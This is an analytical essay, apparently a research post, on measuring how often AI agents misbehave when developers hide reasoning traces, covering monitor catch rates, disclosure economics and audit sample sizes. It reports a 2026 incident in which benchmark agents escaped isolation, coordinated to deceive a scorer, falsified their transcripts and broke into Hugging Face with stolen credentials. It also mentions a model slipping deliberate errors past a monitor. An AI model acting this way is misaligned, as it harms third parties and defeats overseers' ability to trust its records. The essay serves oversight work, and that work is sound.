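OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read the model's activations, a model that reviews the run, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. If each layer receives only what the previous one found suspicious, the losses multiply. Four layers that each pass on 90% of the misconduct they receive would deliver 66% of the original misconduct to people. Reading the final alerts would not show which layer lost the rest, so an overseer would need to sample the runs that each layer dismissed.

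When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in Auto-review mode, very few of its actions may reach a person. A second agent approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Any harmful action that the reviewer wrongly approved would be among the 713 that went ahead without interrupting the user, so the 3 interruptions provide no information about the reviewer's catch rate.

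OpenAI compared the flags from an earlier monitor of its internal coding agents with reports from employees. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which safety and security teams were given to review. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest severity level. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and others they had not reported.

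Employee reports are useful because they don't depend on what the monitor flagged. But employees tend to notice conspicuous behaviour, which a monitor is also likely to catch, so the share of reported cases that the monitor flagged probably overstates its catch rate for subtle misconduct. A small number of reports also leaves the estimate uncertain. If the monitor had flagged all of 10 reported cases, its catch rate could still be as low as 74% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound), even if the reports were a random sample of all misconduct.

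If a monitor missed 1,000 cases in 10 million runs, an overseer reading unflagged runs at random would have to read 10,000, on average, to find one. The overseer therefore has to sample more heavily from settings where misconduct is most likely or would do the most harm, and record each run's chance of selection in order to weight the results.

Some organizations review more than the runs their monitors flag. OpenAI says it evaluates its monitoring system using audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming. Such audits can support a corrected catch rate if they include unflagged runs selected with known probability. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results.

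Outside evaluators also need to ask which runs the monitor covers. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. It separates the claim that monitors cover every internal use of a model from the claim that they would detect a rogue agent. Coverage and detection both affect the catch rate. If the 10,000 runs in the example were part of a total of 12,500, and the other 2,500 had the same misconduct rate but no monitor, another 40 cases would be missed, and the catch rate across all runs would be 80 of 200, or 40%.

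### Testing on known misconduct

An evaluator can avoid verification bias by starting with runs known to contain misconduct and counting how many the monitor flags. METR assigned the side tasks behind its January 2026 catch rates, so it did not need to search for the misses. AISI estimated its cheating monitor's miss rate from examples that people had identified by hand. AISI still describes its cheating figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

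Known cases of cheating may be easier for a monitor to catch than the cases that occur in use. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns of this problem, called spectrum bias, in medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately, because the people in them tend to be more clearly sick or healthy than the patients a doctor normally sees. Examples that people identified by hand have a similar weakness, since they exclude cheating that people failed to notice.

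Evaluators who write their own attacks can make them subtler, but then the result depends on what they write. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that a monitor's measured miss rate depended heavily on how the test attacks were chosen. Any misconduct found in a random sample of unflagged runs is real, but there are often too few cases for a precise estimate. Evaluators can plant as many attacks as they want, but the resulting catch rate applies to real misconduct only to the extent that the misconduct resembles the planted attacks.

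## What a developer's decision to hide traces reveals

An overseer who can't read a developer's traces still knows that the developer chose to hide them. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more about a product than their customers do. In the simplest version of their theory, customers should assume the worst of any seller who withholds information. AI developers have innocent reasons to hide traces, so an overseer who applied the theory unchanged would suspect too many of them.

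### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. Customers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but may not lie. A customer who sees no label can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". For the same reason, a box labelled "at least six" must hold exactly six.

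The argument also applies to traces if releasing them is free. Suppose ten developers have misconduct rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Each knows its own rate and can prove it by releasing its traces. Customers know the range of rates and assume that any developer that withholds its traces has the average rate of all the developers that do so.

| Round | Rates of silent developers | Average of the silent group | Developers that now release |
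|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 5.5% | 1% to 5% |
| 2 | 6% to 10% | 8% | 6% and 7% |
| 3 | 8% to 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% and 10% | 9.5% | 9% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | None |

The developers with the lowest rates release their traces first, because customers would otherwise assume their rates were average. The developers who stay silent then look worse as a group, which gives those with the next-lowest rates a reason to release too. This continues until only the developer at 10% is silent, and customers can work out its rate exactly. Economists call this process unravelling.

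Grossman proves that full disclosure happens even with a single seller whose customers deal with it only once. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

Both proofs require disclosure to be truthful and free. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that truthfulness depends on strong laws against fraud. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know." But if a developer released 6,000 clean traces and said that no others existed, outsiders couldn't check. US state laws give them little help because they require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence to keep, as LaRoche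 (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*.

### Costs and ignorance

Businesses often behave as if unravelling doesn't happen. In 1998, the US National Restaurant Association opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades. If customers had already assumed the worst of any restaurant that kept its grade private, the rule would have changed little.

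The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway when disclosure harms the discloser. Suppose that releasing traces hurts each of the ten developers as much as an extra 2 percentage points of misconduct would, because rivals can train on the traces. The developers at 1% to 5% still release. The one at 6% gains nothing by releasing, because the harm would leave it as badly off as a rate of 8%, which is what customers already assume of silent developers. That is worse than the overall average of 5.5%, but silence no longer identifies the worst developer. If the harm is equivalent to 4.5 points or more, nobody releases anything, and customers learn nothing from silence. Developers also have to remove personal data and dangerous instructions before publishing a trace, which gives them another reason not to release.

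Another obstacle, which Ronald Dye identified in 1985, is that the audience may not know whether the sender has anything to disclose. Suppose releasing is free again, but ten more developers have never measured their misconduct rates and can't prove that they haven't. Their rates also average 5.5%. Developers with rates of up to 6% still release their traces, but those at 7% to 10% can now hide among the ten that don't know their rates. The 14 silent developers average 6.4%, so customers think the worst developer is only slightly worse than average.

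*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, mentions independent researchers' discovery that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May 2026. An outsider who had heard nothing about the attack before then couldn't have known whether OpenAI had concealed it or missed it. An empty reasoning field creates a similar doubt about a single run, because the developer may have hidden the reasoning or the model may not have reasoned at all.

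### How suspicious an overseer should be

Suppose one developer in ten has damaging traces and always hides them. A share c of the other developers also hide theirs, for commercial reasons. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a developer who hides traces has damaging ones is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9c)

| Share of other developers that hide, c | Chance that a hiding developer has damaging traces |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
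| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 10% |

At c = 0, the overseer can draw Grossman's conclusion. At c = 1, every developer hides its traces, so the overseer's estimate stays at the 10% assumed at the start. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw traces of their main models from ordinary customers, so this policy can't help an overseer decide which of the three to worry about.

The starting figure of 10% matters as much as c. If Korbak and colleagues are right that traces can include what training penalizes in answers, even a careful developer probably has some traces that would look bad in public. When nearly every developer has such traces, a decision to hide them doesn't distinguish the dangerous developers from the rest.

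An overseer can learn more from a refusal when granting the request would do little harm to a developer with clean traces, as with an audit under contract. If only a fifth of developers with clean traces refused an audit, and all those with damaging traces did, a refusal would raise the chance of damaging traces from 10% to 36%. Few outside evaluators have such access now, so the share of developers with clean traces who refuse is probably high for audits too.

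Grossman also considers sellers who can't prove their quality at a reasonable cost but can offer a warranty against an outcome that is easy to observe later. A lawyer does this by charging much less for a lost case. Likewise, a developer could keep its traces private and promise to compensate customers whenever system logs show that its agent entered a system without permission. The promise wouldn't reveal to competitors how the model reasons, so a wish to protect that information couldn't explain a refusal to make it. But Grossman assumes that customers can't affect the outcome, and a customer's instructions do affect what an agent does, so a developer with a well-behaved agent might still refuse. The promise also wouldn't cover misconduct that only a trace can reveal.

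Evidence from a second source can change what a developer discloses. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that, under some conditions, each party reveals more when the others do if concealment is costly. If disclosure is costly, each reveals less, and the audience can end up worse off with an additional source. An outside evaluator that publishes its own tests of a model might therefore lead the developer to release fewer traces. A penalty for concealment could reverse that effect.

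### Uniform rules and case-by-case release

If a developer hides every trace from every customer, that policy gives an overseer no reason to suspect one run more than another. Hiding a particular trace is informative only if the developer might have shown the trace from another run.

Suppose customers complain about 100 runs and ask for the traces, and 20 of those runs contain misconduct. If the developer refuses every request, the chance of misconduct in a refused run stays at 20%. If it decides case by case, it might release 72 of the 80 clean traces but only 4 of the 20 that show misconduct. Misconduct would then be present in 16 of the 24 refused runs, or about 67%.

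| | Runs with misconduct | Clean runs | Share with misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4 | 72 | 5% |
| Withheld | 16 | 8 | 67% |

An overseer who judged all 100 runs by the released traces would report a misconduct rate of 5% instead of the actual 20%. If the developer refused a customer's request for a trace, the customer should think that misconduct was more likely than not. Both results depend on how often the developer releases each kind of trace. An overseer who knows only that the developer decides case by case can guess the direction of the bias but not its size.

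A hidden trace can reveal something about a run even when the developer fixed the rule for hiding traces in advance, if that rule depends on what the traces contain. Suppose a filter removes every trace that mentions a password. An overseer who sees that it removed a trace learns that the run involved a password. If misconduct is more common in such runs, the missing trace is a warning sign, even though nobody at the developer chose to hide that particular trace.

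A uniform rule can also be evidence about the developer that adopted it. A company that decides to hide all traces after months of reading them could be reacting to what the model wrote, which can't be true of a company that made the decision before training the model.

### Excerpts in system cards

A system card, the report a developer publishes about tests of a new model, can quote only a few of the thousands of traces those tests produce. Milgrom analyses a similar situation, in which a salesman has N facts about a product but the buyer can take in only k of them. In Milgrom's equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that no unreported fact is better than the worst one reported.

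That assumption limits how good the unreported facts can be, but not how bad. Suppose a developer picks five clean traces from 1,000 to print in a system card. The other 995 could all contain misconduct. Five clean traces drawn at random would be much better evidence, because if half of the 1,000 contained misconduct, all five would be clean only about 3% of the time.

Milgrom's buyer also knows how many facts the salesman had to choose from. Readers of a system card likewise need to know how many traces the excerpts were chosen from, as well as the rule for choosing them, because five excellent traces would be impressive out of ten but not out of 10,000. The redactions in the report on the Hugging Face attack raise similar questions.

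Developers sometimes publish evidence against themselves. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that when it told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, its monitor missed most of the model's deliberate errors. The salesman in Milgrom's model would report something so unfavourable only if everything he left out was at least as bad. A real developer may publish it for other reasons, such as wanting a reputation for candour or expecting outsiders to find the problem anyway. An unflattering excerpt is good evidence that a behaviour occurs, but the developer may have chosen a mild example.

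### Changes in display policy

When a developer stops showing traces, an overseer should ask how likely the change would have been if the traces were harmless. Suppose the overseer thinks a developer would be 80% likely to hide its traces if they had become damaging and 40% likely if they hadn't. The change then doubles the odds that the traces are damaging, which raises a 10% chance to 18%. If competitors made the same change at about the same time, the 40% should be higher and the change less suspicious. A sudden change for one type of task, just after an incident involving that task, would be harder to explain innocently.

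By this standard, Anthropic's changes are weak evidence of worse behaviour. The company replaced full traces with summaries and later made the summaries optional, but it applied each policy to every ordinary customer of a given model. It also had plausible commercial reasons. Outsiders can't test those reasons by checking whether misconduct rose just before a change, because the new policies came with new models whose raw traces customers had never seen.

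### The dispute over motives

Developers say they hide traces to protect their work from competitors, prevent misuse and keep harmful or private material from the public. OpenAI has also argued that a hidden chain of thought "presents a unique opportunity for monitoring models". *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) quotes and criticizes this statement, replying that hiding traces determines whether users and outside auditors can interpret the systems they depend on or evaluate. OpenAI's monitoring argument supports hiding traces from the public, but not from auditors, who also want to monitor models.

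Independent evidence supports the privacy reason. Panfilov and colleagues recovered encrypted traces by having a weaker model from the same provider write them out in plain text. According to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, they decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning that programmers had unknowingly posted in public, and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords. That is about one item for every 570 blocks, so the risk is real but concentrated in a small share of the text. Some traces also contained hazardous information even though the model's final answer had refused the request. These findings justify removing sensitive passages before publication, but they are a weaker reason to withhold everything else.

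The commercial reason is also plausible, although hiding traces gives only partial protection. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained models on the summaries that commercial providers release and found that even these passed on some of the original model's ability. They also tested traces altered to make copying harder. A model trained with a focus on the most useful of these traces scored roughly 50% higher on mathematics problems than one trained on all of them equally. A developer may still reasonably prefer partial protection to none, so these results don't show that the stated reason is a pretext.

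Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of inconsistency for defending US companies that train on the world's writing while condemning Chinese companies that train on US models' outputs. Even if this inconsistency makes the complaint about copying unfair, developers can still sincerely fear being copied, and the value of c depends on whether they do.

Other critics object to models that write down less of their reasoning. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) criticized OpenAI on these grounds after the September reports about Astra's architecture. Unravelling can't pressure a developer to release reasoning that its model never wrote, so such a design could leave outsiders with less evidence than hiding traces, which at least preserves the text for a later investigation.

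O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI undermines accountability when nobody can monitor it, and that developers should not reduce scrutiny to gain capability. Their objection applies whatever the developer's motive. A regulator lacks the same evidence whether a company is protecting a trade secret or concealing misconduct, so it can have good grounds to demand access without first showing that the developer acted in bad faith.

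## The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand raw traces after its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings and explains how OpenAI selected the evidence, so readers can work out which conclusions the traces support.

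### The attack

Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. For many targets the specified flaw could not be exploited, so the task had no honest solution. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a shared software repository, and by July 13 they had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

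The agents on this message board soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way, so they put much of their effort into deceiving the scorer. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part.

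According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How OpenAI selected the evidence

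OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13 and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including what the agents' reasoning was and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The period under review began when an agent first gained administrator access to the shared repository and ended with the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. METR saw only one transcript from before July 6 and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps from the days that followed.

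METR found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript, but it could not rule out that some succeeded after the July 13 end date. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained enough access to delete or edit entries. METR thinks they probably didn't, because it saw only failed attempts and the agents had little reason to.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract with METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

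| Visit | Transcripts with raw traces | How OpenAI found them | Messages traced to an agent in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Search for signs of the intrusion | Not measured |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | The same search | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Search for the message board's name, added to the earlier set | 99 of 100 random messages |

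Investigators first searched the transcripts for terms such as Hugging Face's web domain. This was a sensible way to learn how the attack worked, but it could not show what share of the agents on the board had joined in, because it was more likely to find transcripts of agents that had. In Rubin's terms, the other transcripts were missing not at random.

During the second visit, METR measured how much the set left out. It drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only 3 of those 15 to an agent in the set. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, because the search had missed some matches. Most of the messages about the attack must therefore have come from agents whose transcripts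 the investigators had not seen.

On August 3 METR proposed collecting more data, but said it was willing to proceed without it if the report could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed, saying that the full data would take substantially longer to assemble. METR's next draft, on August 7, warned that the investigators could be missing important events. On August 12 OpenAI sent its own estimate of what was missing and invited the investigators back to analyse a more complete set. The prospect of the warning being published may have influenced OpenAI, but the company may simply have needed the extra days to collect the transcripts.

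The search for the board's name selected agents by their contact with the board, whether or not they attacked anything, so the investigators could now calculate what share had joined the attack. They also repeated the tracing test with 100 new messages, and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for another 6. With one failure in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of messages written by agents in the set has a lower bound of about 94.6%. The test is less informative about agents that posted little, because an agent that posted 500 messages is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that posted one.

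### What changed with the larger set

After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the larger set, they could match messages with the agents that wrote and read them, and so follow joint projects from one agent to the next. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others. METR had mistaken it for a stage in one of the projects.

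The most serious discovery of the third visit was that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts the investigators were reading. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. The first draft would therefore have misled readers about the agents' behaviour even if every statement in it had been true.

### Falsified and incomplete transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain places where the recorded command or result differs from what happened. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". The count is a minimum because the search missed some falsified transcripts, including that of the agent that founded the message board.

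More extensive falsification might have left no sign. METR considers this unlikely because a perfect forgery is far more sophisticated than a crude test, and it would have expected to see some attempts in between. That argument is reasonable for agents that were still learning the technique, but it would be less reassuring for a later model that already knew it.

Agents altered the record of their actions, which overseers usually treat as firmer evidence than the reasoning, while writing openly in their reasoning traces about why they wanted to. At least 20% of the agents in the set expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but a search for attempts to manipulate the reasoning found none. METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. The recorded actions also included preparations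 for falsifying a command, so the traces were not the only clue. But an overseer who saw only the actions would have had the corrupted part of the record without the agents' explanations of what they were doing.

The two published accounts seem to differ on how far the tampering reached. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The statements may refer to different runs or different logs, since OpenAI's appears in a passage about behaviour in training. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither account resolves the difference. So an outsider can't assume that OpenAI's monitors receive an unaltered record.

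Many transcripts also have gaps. Some stop early, and others lost recent activity when the agent's computing environment reset. METR estimates that these resets removed 3% to 4% of the activity after agents found the board. The set contains a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An agent submits its answer at the end of a run, so a transcript that stops early doesn't show the answer. Partly for this reason, METR did not establish which methods of cheating the agents finally used.

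### The AI readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

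Random errors like these would make the findings less precise, but METR also noticed a bias in one direction. The AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission.

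This bias weakens some findings more than others. METR reports that agents rarely reasoned about evading detection by people, and a lenient reader would produce the same result by overlooking doubtful cases. The count of 700 attackers also came from an AI search, but deciding whether an agent attacked a server takes less judgement than deciding whether it meant to deceive someone. METR's doubts about the readers' truthfulness were more serious because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. A second search of even a few dozen transcripts by an unrelated model would have helped show how much the choice of reader mattered.

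### From a hundred excerpts to thirty

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR chose the thirty it considered most important and paraphrased others. It put the paraphrases in curly brackets and added angle brackets where it was unsure what the agent had meant. It also left out at least one passage because it could not paraphrase it with confidence.

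The public excerpts were therefore selected in several stages. AI readers picked out most of the passages that the investigators saw, the investigators chose about 100 of them, and OpenAI's limit reduced the number further. In one public excerpt, an agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". This excerpt was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how common that reasoning was.

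Several paraphrases replace an agent's exclamation with "[Excitement]", and most turn clipped notes into full sentences. Only the verbatim passages are therefore reliable evidence of how readable the model's reasoning was or how emotional its language was.

OpenAI's own report offers much less to examine. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the report, criticises it for including "essentially no verbatim model reasoning". The report instead describes trends from OpenAI's review of millions of runs, such as a rise in unauthorised probing of infrastructure during training. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI classified the traces behind those trends.

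### How many agents would have joined?

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, or 58%. Changing the comparison group produces very different percentages.

| Group | Agents | Share known to have joined |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | 3.5% or less |
| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

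The first row is based on an assumed total of at least 20,000 agents, because OpenAI did not allow the exact number to be published. The 58% includes agents that could not have taken part because their runs ended before the attack began. The last row is therefore the most informative about how agents on the board responded once the attack was under way.

These percentages don't measure how often the model would join such an attack in general. The agents on the board were an unusual group, according to OpenAI's figures. No model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these tasks account for 93% of those discussed on the board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find the board.

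The 3.5% figure also does not measure the share of agents willing to attack, because agents that never found the board received no invitation, and the investigators had no systematic sample of them. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, of which 28,800 stayed off the board and 700 joined the attack. If the other 500 board users were all unwilling, the willing share could range from 2.3%, if none of the 28,800 would have accepted an invitation, to 98.3%, if all of them would have.

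Reweighting can't narrow this range much. An analyst could give more weight to board users with solvable tasks and small budgets, but agents that looked for a way to cheat may differ from other agents with the same task and budget. Transcripts from a random sample of the remaining agents would at least show how many had tried to cheat without finding the board.

### Why the agents joined

The traces are better evidence about motives within the group. An AI reader analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and gave each agent every label that applied.

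| Reason found in the trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When asked for a single main motive, the AI reader chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, but OpenAI's report describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference affects what a developer should fix, because keeping answers off the internet would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and wants to make it look legitimate.

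METR's ranking of the two motives is plausible but uncertain. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn about the scorer. Relabeling about 16 of the 100 agents from one motive to the other would reverse the ranking. It is safer to conclude that nearly all the agents showed some interest in the scorer, because that would hold despite many such labeling errors.

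The sample also comes from a single hour, when the attack was already spreading across the board. It does not represent the agents that started looking for Hugging Face credentials two days earlier, or those that declined to join, at least one of which recognised the activity as malicious. The traces may also understate the group's influence. An agent could join because hundreds of others were doing so but write only about the scorer.

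### The missing alarm

OpenAI was not using its trace monitoring on these tests. It says it had focused on monitoring the use of its models for coding inside the company, rather than research workloads such as evaluations. It also says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That is believable, since many of the agents wrote plainly about cheating and the message board. But OpenAI says that hindsight helped its retrospective reviews find more such behaviour. If the monitor benefited in the same way, its success here would overstate how well it would detect something unfamiliar. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor, so readers can't tell how many other alerts the security team would have received that day.

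An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the shared repository as a message board and a route into the network. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the repository, but OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, a rule that might have helped more in June than a better monitor.

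### The dispute over the terms

Critics of the investigation object that three people with six days and a fixed list of questions could not examine an incident of this size. They point out that the investigation's terms excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which some critics consider at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also had no access to the research model that drove the attack, so they could not rerun the model under different conditions to test their explanations. OpenAI told them it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

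The sharpest criticism concerns the investigation's independence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms, and it decides whether to invite the same investigators again. Some critics conclude that the investigation should not be called independent. Others argue that the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned that agents had begun coordinating before the period covered by their transcripts.

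METR took no payment for the work but accepted free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims.

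According to the report's opening statement, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This partly answers the objection about redactions, because METR could have used the statement to warn readers if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important without acknowledging it. The statement does not cover evidence that OpenAI never supplied. The tracing test provides some protection against such omissions for July 7 to July 13, but the investigators had no comparable test for the last days of June.

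## Random audits of raw traces and what a report should state

METR's investigators couldn't say how many agents outside the message board would have joined the attack, because they had no random sample of those agents' transcripts. Reweighting and sensitivity analysis are substitutes for such a sample, but both depend on assumptions about why some traces are visible. An overseer who picks hidden traces at random doesn't need those assumptions, because random selection is the only reason those traces became visible. If the overseer picks 400 of 4,000 hidden runs this way, each run has a one-in-ten chance of selection, whatever its trace contains.

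Random audits work only if every run can be selected and the developer opens every selected trace. The overseer should select the runs after they have finished, so that neither the agent nor the developer can prepare them. Before the selection, the developer should hand over a complete list of runs with a digital fingerprint of each trace, which would reveal any later edit. Customers could help check that list. Many already store encrypted copies of their agents' reasoning, so an auditor could select traces from a customer's records and ask the developer to decrypt only those.

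### Following up the hidden runs

Statisticians have used this approach since 1946, when Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys*. They proposed posting questionnaires to a large sample, which was cheap, and then sending interviewers to a random selection of the people who hadn't replied. If the interviewers visit one non-respondent in ten, each person they interview represents ten non-respondents.

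In the running example, 60 of the 6,000 visible runs contain misconduct. Suppose an auditor opens 400 of the 4,000 hidden traces at random and finds misconduct in 44, or 11%. That implies about 440 cases among the hidden runs, and the overall rate is

(60 + 4,000 × 44/400) / 10,000 = 5.0%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8% to 6.2%. Without the audit, the worst-case bounds were 0.6% and 40.6%. The audit also shows that the reweighted estimate of 2.56% was wrong, because it implies only about 20 cases in a sample of 400.

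Refusals recreate the original problem on a smaller scale. If the developer withholds 40 of the 400 selected traces, and 40 of the other 360 contain misconduct, the rate in the sample could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. The overall rate would then be between 4.6% and 8.6%, before accounting for sampling error.

### How many traces to read

An auditor who finds no misconduct can still calculate an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random traces are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. Showing that misconduct occurs in fewer than 0.1% of runs therefore takes about 3,000 clean traces. If reading catches only 80% of cases, it takes about 3,000 / 0.8 = 3,750.

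| Rate to rule out | Reading catches every case | Reading catches 80% | Reading catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 375 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 37,500 | 50,000 |

These are minimums, and an audit of that size will often fail an agent that meets the limit. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, 3,000 traces will include at least one case of misconduct 78% of the time. An auditor who wants to allow for one case must plan for about 4,700 traces from the start.

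An audit needs fewer traces when it covers a fixed batch of runs rather than the agent's behaviour in general. In a batch of 4,000, a 0.1% limit allows 4 cases. If there were 5, a random sample of about 1,800 traces would have a 5% chance of missing all of them.

### Oversampling risky runs

An auditor can save effort by reading more of the runs where misconduct is likely. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 hidden runs are high-risk. Misconduct occurs in 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest, so the overall rate is about 0.6%. The table shows three ways to choose 1,000 traces, with each group's result weighted by its share of all runs.

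| Method | High-risk traces | Other traces | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 50 | About 950 | 0.24 points |
| Most precise split | 333 | 667 | 0.14 points |
| Nearly all high-risk | 950 | 50 | 0.43 points |

The estimate is most precise when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of misconduct within it. A simple random sample would need about 2,900 traces to match that precision. Sampling almost only high-risk runs is less precise than ignoring risk, because each of the 50 other traces then represents 1,900 runs.

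Oversampling helps much less when the aim is to show that misconduct is almost absent. Ordinary runs make up 95% of the total, so the auditor would still need about 2,850 clean traces from that group to bring the overall limit down to 0.1%.

### Combining an audit with a monitor

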